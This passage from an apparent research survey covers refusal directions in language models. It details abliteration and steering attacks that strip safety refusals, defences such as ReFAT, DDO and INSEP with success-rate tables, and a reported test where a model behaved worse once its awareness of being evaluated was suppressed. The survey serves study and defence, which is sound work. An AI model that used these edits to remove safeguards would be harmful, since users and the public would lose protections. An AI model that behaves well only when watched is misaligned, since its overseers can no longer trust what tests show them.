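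*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) studies what kind of edit would reproduce the effect of a prompt. It found that popular steering methods don't change activations in the way that instructions do. Edits came closer when their strength varied from token to token and was estimated from the activations themselves, but they still couldn't reproduce the effects of some complex instructions. Part of the gap between edits and prompts may therefore come from adding the same vector at every token, and a more flexible edit might be a better guide to what prompts can do.

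### Whether the results conflict

The theorem and the tampering experiments are compatible because the theorem is about exact internal states, while Che and colleagues measured answers. Slightly different activations usually lead to the same word, and very different ones may too. A prompt can therefore produce the same behaviour as an edit without reproducing the internal state the edit creates, as Akar's German text and the long prompts in Mishra and colleagues' own experiments did.

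Mishra and colleagues are right that an edit's success does not imply that some prompt will succeed, but it can still help to predict whether one will. Che and colleagues need only find that models which are more vulnerable to tampering also tend to be more vulnerable to prompts, and the theorem can't rule out such a tendency. Fine-tuning on harmless text was one of the better predictors, even though changing the weights should also produce activations that no prompt could produce in the original model. Producing such activations therefore presumably doesn't make a test uninformative.

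The remaining disagreement is about how strong the tendency is for refusal and for edits like directional ablation. Nobody has shown that it is strong. The clearest correlations come from unlearning, the nine refusal models showed no correlation with ordinary prompt attacks, and neither paper compares removing a refusal direction with a wide range of prompt attacks across many models. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting vulnerability to prompts and to edits as two separate figures. This seems sensible whichever side is right, and researchers could use enough of these pairs to measure the correlation directly.

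### Edits as a stress test for closed models

Companies with closed models have to decide how to test them before that evidence is available. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that they should tamper with their own models. In his view, if a model has a harmful ability, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger phrase, fine-tuning brings it out at least as well as any other method. A model that withstood a small amount of fine-tuning would therefore be unlikely to show the ability in response to a prompt, and the company could use this to argue that the model is safe to offer. Such tests also take little computation. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuning attack took at most 16 training steps by their count, while one of the prompt searches ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times.

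This argument relies on tampering that fails, and successful tampering tells us much less about whether a prompt would work. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison, steering succeeded on at least 91% of requests for every model, while the forced opening's success rate ranged from 0% to 99.7%. The steering results alone could not have distinguished the hardened Llama from the other models.

A failed edit is reassuring only if the edit was strong. Young's simplest weight edit made a newer Gemma model refuse more often, for reasons that may be unrelated to how it would handle a clever prompt. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models and found that fine-tuning on jailbreak examples was typically the most severe. A company that tested only activation edits could therefore miss weaknesses that fine-tuning would reveal. Cascade's results suggest that the company should also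 try strong prompt attacks spread over several turns.

Researchers can also use activation edits to answer questions unrelated to attackers. Mishra and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic suppressed a Claude 4.5 model's awareness that it was being evaluated, to find out whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. This is difficult to find out with prompts alone. The model had given almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but unsafe behaviour increased when this awareness was suppressed, and one trial had a misalignment rate of 8%. The theorem gives reason to worry about this result, because the edited model was in an unnatural state and some of the bad behaviour may have come from the disturbance itself. Adding random vectors of the same length would help to separate the effect of the disturbance from the effect of suppressing the awareness.

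Attackers can make the same edits to open-weight models themselves, so for these models there is no need to infer anything about prompts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers test for steering, fine-tuning and other changes a downloader could make, because ordinary prompt tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. Few developers have published such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

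## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction suppresses refusal in many chat models and that adding it causes refusal. Researchers disagree about what this shows. The weakest claim is that one direction is enough to control refusal. Stronger claims are that no other direction would work, or that the model has a single internal mechanism for refusing. The original experiments support only the weakest claim, because finding one direction that works doesn't rule out others.

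Whether refusal is one direction or several matters for both kinds of methods. People who edit a model need to know what remains after they remove one direction, and people who only read its activations need to know which direction to read.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random direction and improved it in small steps, keeping the model's weights fixed. The search favoured a direction if removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

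The researchers tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating a trained direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before any edit, 52.8 with the difference in means ablated and 56.7 with the trained direction ablated. Across seven models, the trained directions reduced this loss by 40% on average. Part of the loss evidently came from the direction Arditi and colleagues chose, though they had attributed it to the removal of refusal itself.

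Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone is built on N perpendicular directions of length one, b₁ to b_N, and contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), whose second part would work against refusal while the first part promoted it. Any cone of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions.

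They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But when they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the worst samples became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

### Perpendicular directions that still interact

All the directions in a cone might work through the same mechanism. It is tempting to assume that perpendicular directions don't, because ablating a direction v leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged:

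r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x, since r·v = 0

Ablating one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular direction unchanged only until the next layer. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds half of the first component to the second. The component along r normally becomes 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, but ablating v beforehand keeps it at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction when they trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

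They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating either one does not change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer studied. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found several nearly independent directions that still suppressed refusal when ablated, though those found later tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four suppressed more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers together did not produce a similar gain.

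Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, but a single mechanism could produce the same results. Suppose a model refuses when two of its thousands of coordinates add up to more than 6, and no layer carries information from one to the other. If a harmful request produces 5 and 4, the model refuses, and ablating either coordinate prevents the refusal. If a request produces 8 and 7, the model still refuses after one ablation but not after both. The two coordinates are independent, apart from a slight effect on the activation's length, and ablating both prevents more refusals than ablating one, even though the model has a single refusal mechanism that depends on their sum.

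The search may also favour directions that act like the difference-in-means direction, because the researchers used that direction to produce the answers and refusals for training. They acknowledge that using the same examples for every direction may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

Prompts, as well as edits, can change the activation's alignment with at least one of the new directions. The researchers ran an automated search for text strings that both encouraged an agreeable reply and reduced this alignment. The strings reduced it considerably and got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. Encouraging an agreeable reply may account for some of that success.

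### Eleven directions and one control

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, compares the directions for different reasons to refuse. The researchers collected 11 sets of requests, including harmful requests, requests for professional advice, tasks beyond a model's abilities, incomplete questions and harmless questions that models wrongly refuse. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

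The directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect as one another when added. The researchers chose test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama 3 and almost none in Qwen. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced warnings about harm or illegality, and others produced statements that the model is not human or can't do the task.

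When a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rates can't differ much between directions. But the results were similar at lower strengths, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together.

Ablation revealed much larger differences. The table shows the share of normally refused requests that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
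|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One computed from a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The paper also reports that ablating its general safety direction makes refusals in the safety categories collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the table's underlying figures, in which ablating that direction removed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma.

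A shared component could explain both the similar effects of addition and the different effects of ablation. Suppose each category's refusal direction is an equal mix of a part common to all refusals and a part specific to that category. If the first coordinate is the common part, two categories might have the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), whose cosine is 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. Adding enough of either direction raises the common part until the model refuses, while the category-specific part affects the wording. A model can therefore have many refusal directions that all make it refuse when added.

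Ablation has a fixed strength, so it depends more on choosing the right direction. If a request in the second category produces (4, 0, 4), ablating the first category's direction gives (2, −2, 4). Half of the common part remains, which may be enough to cause a refusal. Averaging 11 such directions dilutes the parts that differ and keeps the common part, so in this idealised example, ablating the average removes the common part completely.

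Joad and colleagues found evidence of such a shared part using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features recurred across kinds of refusal, but many were specific to one or a few. Steering with the ten features most associated with a given kind of refusal again made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts.

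Other studies find that the direction affects the stated reason, but their evidence is more limited. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), raising a set of features linked to harmful content made Gemma 2 9B refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions in the language of content safety. A second set produced 7 refusals in a different style, and random features produced none in 150 trials. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added separate directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety. In a matched pair of prompts, the model's explanation matched the added direction. The effect on the refusal rate varied substantially between model families.

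*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measured the steering dimensionality of refusal, defined as the number of directions beyond which adding more brings little improvement in control. For refusals that come from safety training, this number was one in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general, such as those of a model instructed to refuse every request, even five directions did not give reliable control.

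Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions from harmful and harmless requests but the general ones from written refusals and agreements, so this difference in method may account for some of the gap. They also found that ablating one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse them. In Llama 2, however, the default system prompt had restored many refusals after editing, so how well such an instruction then works must depend on the model or the wording.

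### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models sometimes represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and sometimes refuse a request they represent as harmless. They read harmfulness at the instruction's last token and refusal just after it, and compute a direction for each.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* tests whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects by asking the model about an instruction, where "Certainly" means it is harmful and "No" means it is harmless. A push towards refusing should favour "No", whereas a push towards judging the instruction harmful should favour "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the judgment.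 In a discussion of the post, the researchers add that the results would be mixed without the two prescribed answers, and the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer.

Studies that track the harm and refusal signals through the layers also find that their directions differ. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, in a form shared across languages. The activation change that accompanied refusal was much larger in late layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most about 0.1 at every layer. This could explain why the model detects harm equally well in several languages but refuses unevenly across them. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports the same general structure in five model families.

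However, the harmfulness reading may be less meaningful than it looks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed it in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the instruction's last token explained the readings. For example, if more of the harmful instructions in a test ended in a full stop and more of the harmless ones in a question mark, a direction could separate them by punctuation. The researchers stopped using the harmfulness reading as a comparison for the refusal direction.

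*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked for a direction that captures only the decision to refuse or answer. The researchers started the model's replies to 70 harmful prompts with a mild opening, after which the model refused 41 and answered 29. Since every prompt was harmful, the difference between the two groups' average activations could not simply be a difference in harmfulness. The direction given by that difference predicted the decision only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.648). Adding it during a stronger version of the attack restored refusal in at most 7% of cases. Adding the harm direction did restore refusals, but not selectively. A probe combining about 30 directions predicted the decision much better (AUC about 0.84), although that score may be too high because there were only 70 prompts.

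### Which direction to edit and which to read

The shared-component account implies that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to prevent most safety refusals, but a direction computed from a single kind of request may not work for other kinds. Removing several directions can prevent more refusals, but it also removes more of the other information in the activations. Qwen's answers started to become incoherent when Wang and colleagues ablated three or more directions.

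If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, an edit that suppresses refusal can leave the representation of harmfulness intact. Zhao and colleagues report that even fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses this representation and matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier, against several kinds of jailbreak. A company that hosts an edited model could therefore still use the model's own activations to detect harmful requests.

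Defenders should be careful about using the refusal direction as an alarm, because a successful jailbreak suppresses refusal and may therefore produce a low reading along that direction. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the harm signal remains.

An attacker who only reads activations needs a prompt that avoids refusal, but the model may not need to represent that prompt as harmless. This might be why LatentBreak's successful prompts barely moved towards the harmless region in the plots by Mura and colleagues. Measuring those prompts separately along the refusal and harmfulness directions would test this explanation.

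### Where reasoning models refuse

Everything a reasoning model writes in its chain of thought affects its later activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision by cutting chains of thought off after successive sentences and having the model write ten new continuations from each point. For each of two models, they chose 32 prompts whose outcome varied between chains but was almost fixed once a chain was complete.

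In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on text from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety rules, while the two distilled models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, so the comparison can't show that the training caused the difference.

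In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how the chain of thought affects steering in the same distilled Llama model. They steered by subtracting a refusal direction, using 100 JailbreakBench requests that the model normally refused.

| Steering while the model answers | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Original | 39% |
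| Direction from the end of the chain of thought | Original | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Reused from a steered run | 48% |

With the original chain of thought in place, steering failed on most requests. It worked on nearly all of them when the model also wrote a new chain under steering. About half of the effect remained when the steering stopped but the new chain was kept, so the text itself had some influence on the answer. With only 100 requests, the differences between 39%, 43% and 48% could be noise, but the other differences in the table are too large to be noise.

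Yang and colleagues take the 70% result as evidence that the original chain of thought reinforces refusal. But their table has no unsteered run without a chain of thought. Skipping a step the model was trained to perform might by itself make it answer more often, so some of the increase from 39% may be unrelated to the original chain's content.

The 94% does not necessarily conflict with the weaker effect of ablation that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in reasoning models, because the teams used different interventions and measures. Yang and colleagues subtracted a direction and detected refusals with a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 86% of a small sample. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the component along a direction and scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Yang and colleagues also tested only one model, so their percentages may not apply to others.

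In models that reason before answering, an edit has to be active during both the reasoning and the answer. The chain of thought also gives attackers another target, since anyone who can insert text into it may be able to change the outcome without being able to edit the activations. Defenders can read the chain of thought as ordinary text, but it doesn't always show what determined the answer.

### How refusal training shapes the geometry

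Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why so many refusals share a direction. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words. When training teaches a model to begin its reply with a token t, it pulls the final activation in the direction

w_t − Wp

where w_t is the vector that the model uses to score token t, and Wp is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pulls towards the same w_t.

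Labunets measures the spread of a set of vectors by its stable rank, which is 1 if they all lie along one line and k if they are spread equally over k perpendicular directions. If the vectors represent the opening tokens of refusals, with a perpendicular direction for each distinct token, the stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening token. For 80 refusals, it is 80 / 60 = 1.33 if 60 of them begin with "I", and 80 / 5 = 16 if 16 different opening tokens appear five times each.

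He tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. He took several sets of 60 harmful prompts and subtracted the average harmless activation from each prompt's activation. The resulting vectors in each set had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, which means they lay mostly along a few directions. He then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared copies that refused at similar rates, around 60%. The copies trained on more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals.

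This supports a link between training data and geometry, but only in one small model with a few dozen prompts. Labunets did not try removing several directions at once, the obvious response to refusals that are more spread out. He considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Whether newer models resist the edit

Newer models might spread refusal over more directions and be harder to edit if developers have changed how they train them. The developer of a newer editing method says that removing a direction increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models, using the 972 harmful prompts described earlier. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, before editing and after direction-based edits (averaged over three or four edits).

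| Older and newer model | Difference before editing | Difference after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more than the older one by about the same margin before and after editing, so its higher refusal rate after editing doesn't show that refusal had become harder to remove. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused more before editing but not after. Only the OLMo pair shows a large increase in resistance to editing, ranging from 14 to 61 points depending on the edit.

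Chance could explain much of the rest. Young repeated the search for the best edits only on the smallest pair, where a second run changed refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The newer models also differ from the older ones in design. In the Gemma and OLMo models, normalisation can bring back part of a removed direction. Correcting one edit to account for this reduced refusals in all four of those models, but the OLMo models still differed by 57 points with that edit.

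To find out whether the type of edit matters, Young also tried a method that adjusts the weights so that the internal outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, without estimating a refusal direction. If newer models resist editing because they spread refusal over many directions, this method should lose less of its effect on them. It did in the Gemma and OLMo pairs, but in the larger Qwen pair the newer model retained 34 points more refusal than the older one. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the two kinds of edit differ in several other ways. Young did not measure how many directions refusal occupies in any of the models, but he mentions Labunets's finding as one possible explanation for the OLMo result.

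Nobody has checked how accurately the automatic judge counts refusals by edited models. The number of refusals that remained also depended on the limits Young set on the search and on how far an edit could change the model. His most effective edit of OLMo 3.1 left it refusing 10.8% of the harmful prompts, but an edited version that someone else had published refused only 0.7%.

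## Can training make refusal survive an edit?

Labunets found that a small model trained on refusals with varied openings kept more of its refusals when he removed a single direction. Developers who release a model's weights would like a much stronger effect, because anyone who downloads the model can discard safeguards outside the weights. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to make a model's refusals survive directional ablation and abliteration.

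A developer has to use these methods before first releasing a model, because an attacker can edit the unprotected weights if they are already public. The experiments use publicly available models as stand-ins for unreleased ones.

### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest that refusal is easy to remove because refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the behaviour in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical reason. They then fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions paired with normal answers.

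To attack each trained model, they computed new refusal directions from it and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most while at least 70% of responses stayed coherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary version, before and after removal | Extended-refusal version, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100%, then 20.7% | 100%, then 92.7% |
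| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1%, then 15.1% | 100%, then 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8%, then 13.6% | 100%, then 96.7% |

After the edit, refusal stayed above 90% in all three models with the extra training, but fell by 78 to 80 points without it. The judge only labelled responses safe or unsafe, so it may have counted some gibberish as refusal. But 89.1% of the edited Llama model's responses were coherent, so its true refusal rate would still be about 82% even if every incoherent response had been counted as a refusal.

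Removing the direction also did more damage to the extended-refusal models. Llama's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and the smallest Qwen model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities. That is useful to a defender because an attacker wants a model that still works. Another possible explanation, based on Labunets's account, is that a topic overview begins with different words for each request, so training no longer pulls every refusal towards the same opening token. The experiments tested only the removal of single directions, so they don't directly support either explanation.

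### Refusing while the direction is missing

A developer can also simulate the attack during training. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called ReFAT that does this. For each harmful request in training, ReFAT sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to its average value on harmless requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction as the weights change. The model therefore has to base its refusals on something other than the feature an attacker would normally remove. DeepRefusal (2025) also removes refusal directions during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to refuse without them.

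Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) came to the idea by breaking two other defences, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Both defences make it harder to fine-tune a model for harmful use, but neither includes abliteration in its training. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 13% to 85% on an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, from 2% to 73% on a version protected by SEAM, and from 5% to 26% on one protected by TAR. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer, so these rates are for a persistent attacker.

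Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), adds a simulated abliteration to the training of such defences. They report that it lowers the success rates of abliteration, forcing an agreeable opening, and the two combined by 10% to 20%, which is a modest gain. Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that variants of the edit still succeeded 49% to 68% of the time in ART's own evaluation.

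### Misleading the attacker's estimate

An attacker has to find the refusal direction before removing it, and two methods from 2026 try to disrupt that search. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, which changes the weights that write the refusal signal so that they write random vectors, called aliases, instead. It then adjusts the later layers to respond to the aliases as they did to the original signal.

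Truong used a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. On Llama 3 8B, abliteration lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without AMRA and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma 2 9B, AMRA raised the score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the unedited model's 7.1. AMRA also reduced Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 56% to 34% before any attack.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a larger false one. The method, DDO, repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model. Each neuron responds to the activation's component along the refusal direction and writes into a perpendicular decoy direction. The response is nonlinear and grows roughly with the square of the component when the component is large.

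Suppose harmful requests have a component of 5 along the refusal direction, harmless ones have a component of 1, and both have a component of 0 along the decoy. The attacker subtracts (1, 0) from (5, 0) and gets (4, 0), which points along the refusal direction. If the neurons write the square of the first coordinate into the second, the activations become (5, 25) and (1, 1). The difference is then (4, 24), which points about 81 degrees away from the refusal direction.

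Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong enough decoy limits the overlap between the attacker's estimate and the refusal direction, but a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Removing the direction of (4, 24) from (5, 25) leaves about (0.81, −0.14), so most of the refusal component is removed along with the decoy. This happens because the decoy component is so large that even a slight tilt in the estimate has a large effect on what is removed. In a real model, a layer might read the refusal component before the decoy is added, but the proof doesn't cover this, so the case for DDO depends on its experiments.

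Those experiments gave encouraging results against the standard edit. DDO reduced the attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.8% on Llama 3 8B, and the rate with DDO was between 0% and 8% on five other model families. A run of DDO takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the trained defences in the same study.

The table compares DDO with three of those defences on Llama 3 8B. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, trains a model to divert the activations that precede a harmful answer. RepBend also reshapes activations through training. Heretic is a public tool that searches automatically for an effective weight edit. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack.

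| Defence | Standard edit succeeds | Heretic succeeds | Repeated re-estimation succeeds, worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| Representation rerouting | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

In repeated re-estimation, the attacker removes one direction, computes a new difference in means from the edited model, removes that too, and continues for up to eight rounds. The first round may remove only the decoy, but later rounds get closer to refusal itself. At its worst point, each of the four defences failed on more than half of the requests.

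The DDO figure for this attack comes from a version with eight groups of neurons, which respond to slightly different signals and so create several decoys. If the developer divides a fixed total strength equally among k decoy directions, each has 1/√k of the strength a single decoy would have, so four decoys are each half as strong. More decoys therefore help against an attacker who removes many directions but weaken the defence against one who removes only the first.

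The comparison also shows that a defence's effectiveness can vary widely between models. With representation rerouting, the standard edit almost never succeeded on Llama 3, but it still succeeded on 65% of requests to Gemma 2 9B and 78% of requests to Qwen3 8B.

### Making the two groups overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (2026) argue in *INSEP* that earlier defences mostly leave the activations for harmful and harmless prompts far apart, so an attacker can estimate another usable direction from different prompts, a different layer or a different token. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups of activations overlap along the direction the attacker would compute.

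To measure the overlap, the researchers take each activation's component along the difference in means and define

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separability is 4² / 2 = 8. If training moves the means to 2.2 and 1.8 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 0.4² / 2 = 0.08. When the components follow bell curves, a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.8% of the time before training and about 61% after, compared with 50% by chance.

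Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering the separability by shrinking all the components equally. If the components in the first case were ten times smaller, the gap would be 0.4 and each variance 0.01, so the separability would still be 0.16 / 0.02 = 8.

Each training step begins with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. A search picks the 64 of each kind that the current activations separate most clearly. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to make the activations for those prompts overlap more, so each step targets whatever difference remains. The program recomputes the direction from every new selection, as an attacker who studied the updated model would.

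Overlap alone would be easy to achieve but useless, because a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones can't refuse the right ones. So INSEP also trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as it originally did. A further term trains it to refuse even when someone has already written the start of its reply as if it had agreed.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the difference-in-means direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is no better than chance. A different direction, which accounts for how the activations spread, still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time after training. The model evidently still represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but no longer along the direction that abliteration removes.

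An attacker could remove the other direction instead, so Brugere and colleagues tested that. On the undefended model, it raised harm to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for removing the difference in means. On the INSEP model, harm stayed below 0.04 with either direction removed. They conclude that the second direction tracks the content of the request, because it already separates the groups at the original model's first layer, before the model could have computed whether to refuse. Their experiments show that removing either direction doesn't disable refusal in the defended model, but they don't identify what produces it.

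### Seven defences under five attacks

Earlier studies had each tested a defence against at most one attack from the abliteration family. Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences against five attacks. They trained each defence three times on each of eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated three of the attacks with different random choices, which helps to separate real differences from luck.

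Four of the five attacks edit weights. The first is the standard removal of the difference in means, the second removes the same direction but corrects for its offset, the third, SOM, removes several local directions, and the fourth is Heretic. The fifth doesn't change the weights but forces the reply to begin with an agreeable phrase. The defences included INSEP, ReFAT, ART, AMRA, representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and Booster, which developers use against harmful fine-tuning.

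A classifier based on StrongREJECT scored how harmful each answer was, using questions that were not in any defence's training data. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B. A direct answer is one that addresses the question, and the composite score combines low harm with usefulness.

| Defence | Harm under standard edit | Harm under the most effective attack | Direct answers | Composite score |
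|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 99.5% | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 96.6% | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.770 | 98.4% | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.862 | 83.3% | 0.517 |
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 98.7% | 0.471 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.797 | 0.909 | 98.7% | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.117 | 52.7% | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 98.8% | 0.291 |

INSEP reduced harm under the standard edit from 0.801 to 0.052 and left the model's exam scores unchanged. It also had the highest average composite score on all eight models, with a mean of 0.799 across them, compared with 0.563 for representation rerouting and 0.469 for no defence. When the researchers counted only the most effective attack on each model, INSEP came first on seven of the eight.

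Part of INSEP's lead may come from tuning. The researchers chose its settings after an extensive search, but ran the other defences with the settings from their original papers. When they searched for better settings for several of them on Qwen2.5-7B, representation rerouting reached a composite score of 0.763, much closer to INSEP's. They also tested ART alone, although Kuo and colleagues proposed it as an addition to another defence.

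ReFAT's poor result contrasts with the DDO study, where the standard edit had a 4.4% success rate against ReFAT. The DDO study used a published copy of Llama 3 8B already trained with ReFAT, while Brugere and colleagues trained their own versions of other models. Muhamed and colleagues also found much weaker protection when they trained Mistral 7B with ReFAT, as the edit succeeded on 58% of requests. A developer can't assume that a defence will work on a new model without testing it.

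### How a broken model can look safe

AMRA had lower harm than INSEP under the standard edit in the table, but only about half of its answers addressed the question. A harm classifier gives a good score to any response without harmful help, including nonsense, evasion and refusal. In one example, the AMRA model answered a harmless request about making a prank document with a meaningless document number.

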